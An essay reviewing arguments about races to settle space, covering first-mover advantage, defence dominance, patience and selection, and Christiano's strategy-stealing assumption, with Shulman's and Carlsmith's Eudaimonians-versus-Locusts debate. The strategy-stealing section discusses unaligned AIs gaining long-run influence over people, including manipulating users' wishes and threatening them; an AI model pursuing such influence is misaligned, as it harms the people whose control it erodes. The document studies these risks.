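Arriving first would be much less of an advantage if rivals could easily take claimed stars. Sandberg uses a scorched-earth argument to support his assumption that they can't. A mature civilisation can turn matter into energy, so it can destroy its own resources when an invader approaches. The invader would then gain nothing and would have used resources on the trip, so an invader that only wants resources would do better to stay away. Sandberg makes an exception for invaders with other goals.

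Deterrence depends heavily on the threat, because the trip takes little energy compared with what an invader could gain. In a post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman estimates that a probe could eventually harvest 10^25 times the energy its journey used. An invader could lose millions of probes and still gain far more energy from one star than it used, as long as the star is still there.

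A defender might not carry out the threat, because burning everything once the invaders have arrived hurts the defender too. If people live around the star, or the invaders offer to share it, giving in might be better by the defender's own values. A defender could solve this by making the destruction automatic in advance. Otherwise the threat is most believable from agents with nobody to protect and no interest in compromise, which gives them an advantage over kinder ones. The defender also needs enough machinery to destroy what it holds. A 30-gram replicator that has just landed can't scatter a star, so a claim may be weak for some time after the first probe arrives.

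In his 2025 essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that defenders would usually win without destroying anything, though he warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specific points. Rob Wiblin presents the argument in a talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He imagines two neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, each with a single mature civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars.

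The attacker could use the power of its whole galaxy to fire a laser strong enough to blow up the Earth in about a thousandth of a second, and its targets would have no warning. But the attacker sees those targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam would hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but miss habitats that had changed course at random. Fast projectiles could steer towards moving targets, but at 90 per cent of light speed the defender would have up to 250,000 years of warning. A defender with nearby lasers would only need to nudge the projectiles off course.

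Invasion ships would have to carry all the fuel they need to brake, and their exhaust would point straight at the defenders for thousands of years. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), adds that magnetic sails wouldn't hide the ships either, because the drag would make them glow in every direction.

Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that a land grab lasting a few million years will decide who owns nearly everything. A group that values destruction for its own sake might still attack, though it couldn't expect to wipe out a well-prepared defender.

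I would expect the broad conclusion to be sturdier than the details.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of the physics, accepts that the core claim may be right but rejects several steps in the argument. One is that habitats could shelter behind a large black hole, whose gravity would in fact focus the attacker's light. Warning times also shrink quickly as projectiles get faster, from 250,000 years to about 25,000 at 99 per cent of light speed and about 2,500 at 99.9 per cent. Scattered habitats that keep moving are the safest way to live, but they use a galaxy's energy less efficiently than fixed collectors around its stars.

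More seriously, the argument assumes that the two sides are far apart and that both are mature and well established. Sandberg's two groups start at the same star, where light crosses the gap between them in minutes or hours. A group that expects to lose the race has a reason to attack before anyone launches, while its rival is still close. Military writers who study conflict near the Earth tend to worry about the attacker's advantage. *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) examines the doctrine of the US Space Force, which includes avoiding surprise and denying rivals the advantage of moving first. Attack could therefore be easy early on, and defence dominance between galaxies would later protect whoever had won.

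If it does hold, the first division of space could last. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) addresses the common objection to trying to improve the long-term future that the effects of anything done now will wash out. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* replies that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, their first owners could in principle hold them indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

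Holding a star against outsiders doesn't guarantee that the people who funded the expedition benefit from it. Shulman writes in Reflective Disequilibrium that colonists might treat the home system as another trading partner, and suggests that very stable artificial intelligence might be needed to uphold property rights over such distances. Sandberg warns of major waste if groups lose contact before agreeing on good rules. Conflict gives groups a reason to use resources too early, which could reduce what they eventually achieve by a factor of 10^30.

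### Races between strangers

Civilisations that evolve in different galaxies start at different times and don't watch each other's launches. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, S. Jay Olson models them as bubbles that appear at random places and times and grow until they fill space, like steam bubbles in boiling water. He assumes that each civilisation reaches the limits of technology almost instantly on a cosmic timescale, so later arrivals never have the better technology they would need to take over settled space.

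Olson measures first-mover advantage as the average final volume of an early civilisation divided by that of a later one with the same strategy. In his baseline scenario, civilisations expand at half the speed of light and have already filled about 88 per cent of the universe. A civilisation that starts today can expect about 300 times the volume of our local supercluster of galaxies, but a very early one can expect several hundred times that volume. A type of civilisation's share of space also depends on how often it appears multiplied by the cube of its speed, so one that expands a tenth as fast as another must be a thousand times as common to get the same share, if both take equally long to fill the space they reach.

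*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson and three co-authors, defines a "grabby" civilisation as one that expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts unless another displaces it. In this "grabby aliens" model, all such civilisations expand at the same rate, because competition pushes each towards the fastest practical speed. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) makes a similar assumption. The earliest grabby civilisations tend to end up with the largest volumes, while later ones get the gaps between them.

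The main evidence for the grabby model is that humanity seems to have appeared early. Evolution probably needed several very unlikely steps to produce us, and the chance of completing n such steps grows with the nth power of the time available. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should appear far in the future. But if expanding civilisations soon fill the universe, later ones have nowhere empty to evolve, which makes our early appearance less surprising. The paper estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

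A head start matters much less between civilisations that start far apart than between groups from one star. When two groups leave the same star at the same speed, the one that leaves a day earlier reaches every target first. When two distant civilisations expand towards each other at speed v, a head start of Δt moves the border between them by only vΔt/2. At half the speed of light, a head start of 300,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed, moves the border by 75,000 light years, which is less than the width of the Milky Way. To gain much more territory, a civilisation has to be many millions of years ahead. Differences in when life began and how fast it evolved could easily produce such a lead, but no plausible difference in how quickly two species invent rockets would.

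Sandberg concludes that a civilisation expecting alien rivals should concentrate on targets at about the typical distance between civilisations, because there is little matter closer in and others will probably have claimed whatever lies much further out. If rivals are rare enough, they are beyond the reachable universe and there is no race with them.

Both cosmological models leave open what happens at the borders between civilisations. Olson assumes there is no reconquest. The grabby model needs no assumption about borders except in its calculation of final volumes, which assumes that civilisations stop where they meet. That is a reasonable guess if Wiblin is right that attacks between galaxies get harder as the distance grows.

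The estimate of how fast grabby civilisations expand is less secure. Hanson and his co-authors infer that they expand at more than half the speed of light, because slower ones should be visible as huge patches in our sky and we see none. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) objects that expansion by machines might be hard to see, in which case an apparently empty sky is much weaker evidence of high speed. Hanson and his co-authors accept that if the changes civilisations make are subtle, we can't infer their speed from the sky. Civilisations could then be expanding more slowly, and an early start would gain them fewer light years.

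## The patient altruist: Christiano's argument that selection favours long views

In Sandberg's race the richer group can take everything, so the outcome depends heavily on who is rich at the start. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that competition shifts influence towards whoever cares most about the distant future, and that what people want for the distant future is mostly good. If he is right, the future could go well even if no agent ever discovers a moral truth.

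### Why selfishness may not be an advantage

Christiano argues against the common view that long competition will strip away kindness because natural selection rewards self-interest. He compares an agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people to one that wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first started making people happy right away, the second could take all the stars. The first would do better to gather resources, or join with others to stop its rival's expansion, and make people happy later. Both agents would then compete in much the same way, so the competition wouldn't favour the selfish one. This is a hopeful implication of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, because it means that good values need not put an agent at a disadvantage.

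He then has to explain why evolution produced so many selfish animals. One reason is that animals plan badly. They act on drives, such as hunger and fear, that happen to lead to survival and offspring, instead of working backwards from a distant goal. A creature like this spreads only if it wants to spread, or wants something that quickly leads to spreading. Christiano sees the same pattern in organisations. Those that value growth for its own sake grow aggressively, while others find it hard to grow as a means to something else without compromising their values.

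The other reason is that animals copy their values badly. Parents can't choose what their children will care about. A charitable foundation can expand only by hiring, and new staff slowly pull its values back towards those of the hiring pool. This value drift limits selection, which can only build on traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next.

Christiano thinks machine intelligence could remove both limits, since its builders might be able to set the next generation's values directly. Agents that plan well and copy themselves faithfully would all have reason to gather resources, whatever their goals. But those who cared more about the present would spend more on it, so selection would favour patience. Christiano expects the people who care today about what happens in a thousand years to have the most influence then.

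### Compound interest

Suppose two people have equal fortunes that earn 5 per cent a year. One spends nothing, and the other spends 2 per cent of her wealth each year, so her fortune grows by 3 per cent. After 300 years the saver is (1.05/1.03)^300, or about 320, times richer. The spender's fortune has also grown, about 7,100-fold, but her share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to 0.3 per cent. In Sandberg's race a 1 per cent advantage can be enough to win every target, and the saver is 1 per cent richer after about six months.

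Economists have a stronger version of this result. Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if households differ in patience, the most patient will end up owning all the capital, and later economists proved it for standard models of growth. As patient households save, capital becomes more plentiful and the return on it falls until it is just high enough for the most patient households to hold on to their wealth. Everyone else finds that return too low to be worth waiting for, so they run their savings down.

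This extreme outcome depends on the details of the economy. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add a steady stream of newcomers who arrive with no wealth. In their model, either the most patient own everything or less patient people keep some capital too. A government can move the economy from the first outcome to the second by issuing public debt, taxing labour income or subsidising capital.

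Evidence from real people also links patience to wealth, but the effect is small. In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020) measured the patience of middle-aged Danes in experiments with real rewards and compared it with official records of their wealth. Patient people were wealthier, even after the researchers controlled for education, income and parental wealth. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Patient people are wealthier*, the most patient group ranked 6 to 7 percentiles above the least patient on average. However, the participants had only had a few decades to save, far less than 300 years.

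Altruists might take saving to extremes. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who support a public good and differ in patience. In equilibrium, the patient ones often invest everything for long periods. But as *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* points out, waiting gains little unless investments grow faster than the economy. They can't do so for ever. If the economy grows at 3 per cent a year, a fortune that starts as 1 per cent of it and earns 5 per cent would equal the whole economy in about 240 years. Returns must fall before then, so the figure of 320 is better read as illustrating how quickly shares can shift than as a forecast.

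### Why the patient haven't already won

If patience pays so well, it is odd that patient savers don't already run the world. Hanson takes up this puzzle in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*. Financial returns have long been well above growth rates, so anyone with a long view could have bought future influence cheaply, and hardly anyone has. He considers three explanations:

- Genes still control our behaviour. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so evolution would lead parents to value returns a generation away about half as much as returns now. With 30-year generations this is a discount of about 2.3 per cent a year. A commenter objects that ageing explains the discount better.
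- People are bad at long plans. Projects that cost over a billion dollars make up 8 per cent of world output, and most run late, exceed their budgets and lose money overall. Managers can also steal or waste a large hoard.
- Cultures learn slowly. They have found ways to invest in the distant future in a few areas, such as teaching a religion to the young, but have no general method.

Hanson leans towards the third, which leaves room for improvement. In *Long Views Are Coming* he notes that foragers planned little further ahead than a hunt, that farmers learned to save grain for the winter, and that today's organisations can plan a few years ahead. If competition keeps rewarding longer plans, agents who can plan effectively for the distant future should eventually dominate. He calls the date when this happens "Long View Day" and would like to bring it forward. He describes the competition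 as a race to the top because each nation, firm or family gains by learning to plan further ahead, though he thinks fights over which future to aim for could continue.

*Long Views Are Competitive*, also by Hanson, is less comforting. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and meals to make art, but someone who cares about the next decade has to earn a living and keep her friends. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year but may not survive several decades. The further ahead agents look, the more competition limits the goals they can pursue. Hanson complains that most people who claim to take a long view argue about what they want and assume that someone can control the competition.

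Christiano and Hanson both expect patience to win, but they disagree about how many of their other values the winners can keep. Much depends on whether acting on a value puts an agent at a disadvantage before the competition ends. Agents can postpone their plans for the final use of the stars, just as Shulman thinks settlers could postpone enjoyment, but a wish for leisure or for gentle treatment of rivals holds them back in every round. Christiano accepts part of this, since he expects preferences about what happens to oneself to lose their influence eventually. Even if his patient altruists win, they might live much like Hanson's frontier colonists until then.

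### What people want for the distant future

A patient agent may not be benevolent. It could wait a million years to build a monument to itself, so Christiano needs a separate argument that patient people want good things. He asks what would remain of our collective preferences if we set aside everything people want in the near term.

His evidence is informal, and he admits that it comes mostly from academics and intellectuals. When people think about the distant future, they tend to reason in ways that others would praise. They usually want to act on the values they would hold after reflection, and they dislike the idea of permanently fixing hasty ones. People who care most about their own nation or family rarely want a large fraction of civilisation's resources for it, and wanting one group to flourish is fairly similar to wanting people in general to flourish. Christiano also thinks that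 concern for others tends to widen as people become more secure and consider more arguments.

Christiano guesses that if people bargained successfully, the resulting mixture of long-term preferences would be worse than his own values, as he judges it, by a factor of perhaps 10 but probably not 1,000. He calls this only modestly worse, although a factor of 10 means losing 90 per cent of the possible value. Because he measures value roughly in proportion to resources well used, that loss is about as bad for him as a 90 per cent risk of losing everything. He still gives avoiding disruptions priority over making people more altruistic, because he expects altruism to gain influence anyway.

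Christiano thinks altruists would create most of the value even with 1 per cent of the resources. Selfish owners have little reason to create large new populations or to make sure those who come later enjoy their lives, and they might fill their space with machinery that feels nothing. If he is right, his forecast depends less on altruists winning most of the resources, but only if what happens with the other 99 per cent is roughly neutral in value. If its owners cause suffering on a large scale, a small altruistic share can't make up for it.

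In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, identifies three unstated assumptions. People must build reliable long-range planners before their values change much further, they must give those planners altruistic values, and the planners must be able to survive competition with less careful rivals. Christiano puts the chance that we will manage the transition between 50 and 90 per cent. On the third assumption, he replies that a rival who can't reason about the future is weak in the long run and could succeed only through an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. Dai still worries that planners with stable values might be too inefficient to survive unless they had no competitors.

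### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano later stated precisely what it would take for competition to be neutral between values. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) concerns a world that people share with unaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with what people want. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is "flexible" if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that would have worked for her opponent.

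Christiano borrows an argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. The people could be divided into 99 groups, each as large as the AI and as effective at gaining influence. By symmetry, each of the 100 competitors can expect 1 per cent of the final influence, so people can expect to keep 99 per cent. A minority can't always copy a majority's strategy. If the majority trades mainly with those who share its values, a minority that does the same has fewer partners.

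Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

| Source of failure | How some values gain an advantage | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | If people can build only AIs with unwanted goals, smarter AI helps those goals and no others | The most important failure |
| Value drift | Each generation has different values from the last | Important in the past, but he trusts later generations more than AI |
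| Institutions | Organisations may work best if they pursue short-term measures of success | A real problem, but smaller than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | A rival that doesn't need people can threaten to release a plague | People could go into storage and revive later, though most would hate this |
| Manipulation | If an AI serves a person's wishes, a rival can attack it by changing those wishes | Isolation would help, but people may not accept it |
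| Uneven persuasion | A simple ideology may be easier to spread than subtle values | Probably matters more than fragility |
| Threats | One per cent of agents might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half | Could be a big deal |
| Recklessness | Agents who don't mind destroying the world can take useful risks | Probably minor |
| Coordination | Agents with simple, explicit values can combine forces more easily | Probably minor, since people can use lotteries or shared government |
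| Simulations | Much of our influence might come through simulated copies of our civilisation | Too strange to judge, with no obvious failure |
| Other preferences | People spend on the present while an AI invests everything | A one-time loss, which a tax on savers might partly reverse |

The last row makes the same point as the story of the two fortunes. If people invest only a tenth of their resources and the AI invests everything, the AI's share of influence could rise from 1 per cent to nearly 10. Scruples about how to gain resources cause a similar problem, because locusts, imagined agents that want only to expand and consume as fast as possible, have none. Christiano still considers the assumption a good enough approximation to reason with. He adds that, besides copying a minority, a majority can stop it from doing something harmful.

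Dai's main objection is that an AI following its user's wishes step by step will repeat the user's mistakes, while an unaligned AI can plan freely. He compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The player can see that her opponent is getting better positions, but this doesn't tell her which move to make. She can keep up only by handing every decision to a program of her own, and then she no longer controls the game.

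Christiano replies that he has broader instructions in mind, such as "acquire influence that I can use later". If the AI understood that rivals were gathering more useful resources, it would realise that its user wanted it to do the same. This is a reasonable answer if people can build an AI that understands such an instruction and carries it out faithfully. But they would first have to solve the first problem in the table, so anyone who expects alignment to fail has no reason to be reassured.

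Dai also objects that even a one-time loss could be a large share of the universe's potential value, and that some important decisions might not be safe to postpone while agents compete for resources. An unaligned AI might also deliberately use methods that cause great suffering, so that decent agents would refuse to copy them. Christiano isn't sure this is possible, but he concedes that people who want a lifeless universe have an advantage, because they have nothing to protect.

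### Fanatics are patient too

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing suffering on a vast scale, has published a detailed criticism of the 2013 argument. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, separates two kinds of people who care strongly about the future. "Aligned longtermists" roughly share Christiano's values. Fanatics, such as Nazis and religious extremists, have values he would find appalling. Crawford calls everyone else a shorttermist and models how the groups spread with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

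dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the average rate for the population. A group's share grows if it spreads faster than average. Suppose aligned longtermists start at 1 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.5 a year, while shorttermists spread at a rate of 1. The longtermists reach 10 per cent within five years and 60 per cent within ten. These rates are illustrative, and no one has measured the real ones.

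Suppose we add fanatics who start at only 0.2 per cent but spread at a rate of 1.8. The aligned group rises to just over 20 per cent, by which time, under the equation, the fanatics make up about half the population. After 15 years they make up about 94 per cent. Both groups are patient and outgrow the short-termists, but the fanatics win, and their values are terrible.

Crawford admits that no group of fanatics is likely to keep spreading faster for ever. In another run of the model, ten fanatical groups take turns to spread at a rate of 2, while the other nine spread at 0.8. The aligned group stays at 1.5 and eventually outnumbers each of them, since a fanatical group averages 0.92. This seems closer to how such movements behave. Nazism and Maoism, two of Crawford's examples of rapid spread, both lost most of their power within a few decades. Still, fanatics could win with a single boom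 if they used it to make their values permanent.

Influence also depends on more than numbers. Aligned longtermists may reason better and be more willing to compromise, which could win them allies, while fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence critics. Crawford also argues that people who care about the future have reasons to hesitate before drastic action, because they understand how much is at stake and know they could be wrong about the consequences and their own values. Shorttermists may act without that hesitation. His example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement, whose effects could outlast the politics behind it. This is a good reason to doubt that only the patient will shape the future, though a lasting effect doesn't give the short-sighted continuing control.

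Even if aligned longtermists were in charge, they might build an AI that didn't share their values, or they might lock in values they would later reject. Crawford concludes that we have no principled way to put a probability on the future being good. This is a bigger problem for Christiano's claim that selection for patience is "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future" than for his more cautious estimate in the comments.

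### Drift and theft

Selection can preserve patience despite value drift, much as it preserves thrift on Hanson's frontier. If the saver's fortune passes to an heir every 30 years, patient families on average lose no share of wealth to the spenders as long as fewer than 44 per cent of heirs waste the whole fortune.

Selection doesn't protect altruism in this way. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson observes that evolution selects for creatures that behave as if they wanted many descendants in the long run. A patient altruist can behave this way as well as a patient egoist can, so selection won't remove the altruist, which is why Christiano's argument is hopeful. But if her heirs lose their altruism by chance, selection won't restore it. If 10 per cent of patient families lose their altruism at each handover and none regain it, about 35 per cent are still altruistic after 300 years and almost none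 after 3,000.

Machines that copy themselves perfectly would prevent value drift, but they would also preserve mistakes. Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, credits cultural evolution, and especially competition between groups, with the rise of large-scale cooperation. He warns against locking in values too early and prefers a society that stays open to variation. Similarly, Christiano is relaxed about ordinary drift between human generations because he thinks our own values came from a long series of such changes, and that our descendants may be wiser than we are. He worries more about unfamiliar changes, such as those that genetic engineering might cause.

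Governments and thieves are a more immediate threat to a patient fortune. An extra tax of 1.9 per cent a year on the saver would cancel her advantage over the spender. So would an extra 1.9 per cent annual risk that someone takes everything, because only about one fortune in 320 would then last the 300 years. Few fortunes have lasted that long, and a large hoard that does nothing visible for anyone is a tempting target. Hanson suggests this is why cultures have tended to invest in converts, children and prestige, which are harder to steal.

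Christiano can reply that a patient agent has as much reason to defend its wealth as to accumulate it, and might spread it around or buy political support. Defence dominance, if it holds, would also help after settlement. But the saver needs time to build her fortune, and has to keep it until settlement begins. If the race for space starts in a century, she will be about seven times richer than the spender, which is plenty in Sandberg's model. If a less patient group launches in secret next year, or the main rivals agree to divide space before anyone leaves, she will have had almost no time to benefit from her patience.

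## Happy settlers against locusts: when good values cost speed

Christiano's patient altruists can win only if they can put off acting on their values until the competition is over. Shulman had already asked in 2012 how well this would work in a race to colonise space. He imagined two neighbouring advanced civilisations that start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians, whose name comes from the Greek word for flourishing, want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to extend their territory as fast as possible, and their colonies contain little happiness, or more misery than happiness.

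Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians and the Locusts would end up with nearly equal shares of the universe, because the Eudaimonians can travel just as the Locusts do until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start making anyone happy. An even split without waste would be half as good as a universe that belonged to the Eudaimonians alone. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, nobody could do much to prevent the waste.

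### How much do good values weigh?

A self-replicating probe needs star maps, a library of technology and an artificial intelligence to run it, which together might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman suggests that instructions to create happy lives at the end of the journey would add perhaps one part in a billion to this data. Data weigh far less than engines, shields and construction machinery, so the extra instructions might slow a probe by only about a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts, a distance light crosses in under four days. A meteorite or an awkward gap between stars would make more difference.

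His second argument is that the reachable universe is finite. If unclaimed stars went on forever in every direction, any speed penalty would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. Even a penalty of one trillionth would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light years behind after a trillion trillion light years, and they would be surrounded long before that. In our universe, the race for stars ends before such a small difference can matter.

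How small the speed penalty has to be depends on how far apart the rivals start. Suppose both launch at the same moment at nearly the speed of light, neither can block the other's probes, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If they start a distance D apart and one is slower by a small fraction ε, the slower one gets only the galaxies inside a ball with a radius of about D/2ε. When that ball is much larger than the reachable universe, the border between the rivals is almost flat and they split the reachable galaxies nearly evenly.

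| Speed penalty | Slower side's share if rivals start 10 light years apart | 2.5 million light years apart | 1 billion light years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | 49.9% | 50% | 50% |
| One billionth | 3% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 per cent | Almost nothing | Less than a millionth | About 44% |

So Shulman's estimate of a trillionth is safe even for close neighbours, but a billionth would be dangerous for them. The calculation leaves out luck, which helps the slower side. A billionth means a lag of about 16 light years at the edge of the reachable universe, which a few decades' delay at a single launch site could more than offset. A 1 per cent penalty means a lag of 165 million light years, which no plausible run of luck would make up.

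Third, Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians' values would survive the journey. Animals pass on many small errors when they reproduce, but computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the odd one out. If each copy of an instruction has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error, the chance that at least two of three copies are wrong is about three in a trillion. Mutant colonists who care only about speed should therefore be very rare. But the same technique would keep the Locusts' values just as stable.

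The fourth argument concerns Hanson's burning of the cosmic commons. Early on, the Eudaimonians would burn resources too. If sacrificing one galaxy gained them a thousand that the Locusts would otherwise have taken, they could make many more people happy. The gains shrink as space fills up. Once the same sacrifice would gain only a tenth of a galaxy, the Eudaimonians would stop, while the Locusts would carry on burning ten galaxies for every extra one they claimed. Shulman imagines the Locusts taking whole clusters of galaxies apart to build telescopes, so they can send the frontier advice that briefly raises its speed by a trillionth. He argues that most of space already has an owner by then.

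In the comments on the post, Hanson agreed that whoever controls much of the early frontier can control much of what remains unburned at the end, if they first compete as aggressively as everyone else and use a place for their own purposes only once it has fallen too far behind to affect the race. He wrote that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. That is probably true of a finished probe, but the people who build it need enough self-control to spend their lifetimes on a project that will make nobody happy for billions of years.

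### Why Locusts might win anyway

In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less confident. He assumes that AIs do nearly all the work in the distant future and faithfully serve whatever values they are given. This rules out any disadvantage good values might have because AIs are hard to steer. He asks whether people with good values could still lose because of what they care about.

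By the reasoning behind Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, many goals don't seem to slow an agent's expansion. Even a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible, has to gather resources before it can use them. Locusts, by contrast, have no later use in mind. Carlsmith imagines them arriving in a new galaxy and burning all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something, even paperclips, would think this was crazy.

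Shulman answers part of this with his fourth argument. The Eudaimonians would also burn a galaxy if it gained them more than one in return, so Locusts have an advantage only where burning a galaxy gains less than one. That could still be a lot of territory if each burned galaxy gained almost one in return.

Good agents could also be at a disadvantage if they have scruples about lying or stealing, or a duty to protect fragile people. Carlsmith is wary of the reply that liberal societies have been highly competitive, because that evidence covers only about a hundred years and a few of the possible ways to organise a society.

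He also admits that choosing Locusts as the rival is "a little cheat-sy", because no one should expect their values to be at least as competitive as every possible alternative, and he picked the one that is hardest to beat. Real-world competition may never produce such agents. Shulman doubted that many people would pay to launch them, since an expedition requires mobilising huge resources, and replicators that only replicate are not an exciting cause.

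But agents could gradually become more locust-like. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who starts to value power or growth for its own sake may gain a slight advantage, and that selection could then strengthen that tendency. Christiano had noticed a similar pattern in organisations that value growth. The philosopher Nick Land goes further and sees capitalism as already heading towards the pursuit of power for its own sake.

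### A race that one side enjoys

Many harmful races continue when every competitor would like to stop. Two countries may both build large arsenals because each fears the other, even though both would be safer and richer with small ones. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about races like this because all sides gain from an agreement, and better technology might help them keep it. He thinks people often confuse these races with ones in which one side has values that make it a stronger competitor.

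In a simple model, two players each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second, empty one. Each player's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the resources the two burn in the race. A settler wants to end up with as many usable resources as possible, while a Locust wants only to take territory and doesn't mind burning everything it owns. The version with two settlers comes from an online discussion of strategy-stealing. In the last two rows, a Locust replaces one of the settlers.

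| Situation | First settler burns | Rival burns | First settler's share of the second galaxy | First settler ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two settlers agree not to race | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 galaxy |
| Two settlers race | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Settler races a Locust | 0.21 | 0.5 | 29% | 0.59 |
| Settler burns as much as a Locust | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |

When two settlers race, each burns a quarter of a galaxy without gaining any territory, so both would be better off if they both stopped. A settler facing a Locust could win half of the second galaxy by burning everything, but it would have less left to use than if it let the Locust take most of the territory. The settler knows the Locust's strategy and could copy it, but doesn't want to because that would destroy what the settler is competing for.

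Carlsmith concludes that the settler can't persuade the Locust to stop burning, since burning is what the Locust likes. Likewise, he argues that two frightened countries can both disarm, but a Locust enjoys building weapons and has no reason to stop. A Locust might still accept some deals, though. In the model, the settler could offer it slightly more than 71 per cent of the second galaxy to call off the race. The settler would keep nearly 0.79 of a galaxy's worth of resources instead of 0.59, while the Locust would get a bit more territory and could still burn its own share. A Locust might therefore accept a border, but it would never accept a limit on burning. Whether it respected the border afterwards would depend on how well the settler could defend it.

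*Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* makes a related objection to Christiano's assumption. His argument from symmetry works best when competitors divide a prize of fixed size, but competitors for space can destroy part of the prize while they fight over it. One reply in the discussion is that strongly locust-like values aren't that likely, so most competitors should be able to negotiate. But negotiation may still favour whoever can credibly threaten to burn everything, even if they never carry out the threat.

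### How much can burning gain?

Carlsmith's figure of 1 per cent is only an illustration, and the speed of light limits how large the real figure could be. If settlers already travel at 99 per cent of light speed, no rival can be more than about 1 per cent faster. A probe needs about 3.5 times as much energy to fly at 99.9 per cent, which makes it 0.9 per cent faster. Reaching 99.99 per cent more than triples the energy again and adds only another 0.09 per cent. Some participants in the debate conclude that everyone can get close to the maximum speed with a tiny fraction of their resources. This is reassuring for civilisations that start far apart, but not for neighbours, who can lose nearly everything to a rival that is 0.09 per cent faster. Neighbours are safer if dust or gas keeps all probes below the same speed limit.

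A Locust could still use up resources to launch more probes instead of faster ones. It has fewer chances to do this if probes fly directly to their targets, though Sandberg warns that competition could change how such settlers behave.

Much also depends on whether space favours defenders. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that it does, and their confidence surprises him. If they are wrong, a settler might have to devote a lot of resources to weapons for as long as Locusts are nearby. A commenter on the talk puts the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80 per cent, and guesses that leaving Locusts alone would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. The arithmetic seems to assume that the Locusts take everything if defence is hard and almost nothing if it is easy. But a Locust that reaches a galaxy first can also defend it, so easy defence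 protects the settlers only if burning doesn't help the Locusts arrive first.

It is also unclear how bad a universe full of Locusts would be. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that it would contain nothing of value or a great deal of suffering, but he also thinks the name may prejudice people against it. Locusts have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would keep learning. When a questioner suggested that a mindless blight might eat galaxies more efficiently, Carlsmith agreed this was possible but thought rivals would eventually force Locusts to be clever. If every sufficiently intelligent agent that models itself is conscious, a Locust world would contain a lot of consciousness. It might also contain a huge variety of competing forms of life, as wild nature does. Carlsmith is more doubtful that Locusts would be kind, since competitors have a reason to cooperate with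 the strong but little reason to be nice to the weak.

### When expansion itself does harm

The Eudaimonians can wait because the good they want comes at the end. Settlers who also want to avoid causing harm along the way have a harder problem. Jim Buhler, who writes about which values are likely to control the long-term future, developed this point in a 2023 series of essays.

Buhler starts from what he calls the grabby values selection thesis. Some values lead their holders to expand more, so other things being equal, we should expect those values to be more common among the agents who end up with the most space. Selection can act between civilisations, when the more expansionist ones take more territory, or within a civilisation, when its most expansionist members gain control. Buhler expects selection within a civilisation to be much stronger unless the civilisation fixes its values early,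 because there is more room for repeated competition within one civilisation than between several. He regards the thesis as trivially true but is unsure how large the effect is.

Hanson's idea of a "dream time" is one reason to expect more selection in future. He suggests that we live in an unusually rich period, when people can survive with almost any beliefs and values, and that they couldn't do so under fiercer competition. A reader of Buhler's essays replied that selection within our civilisation looks fairly weak so far, and that the people who seek control of advanced AI seem greedier for influence than average, but not drastically so. Buhler answered that the race for space hasn't begun, so we shouldn't expect its effects yet.

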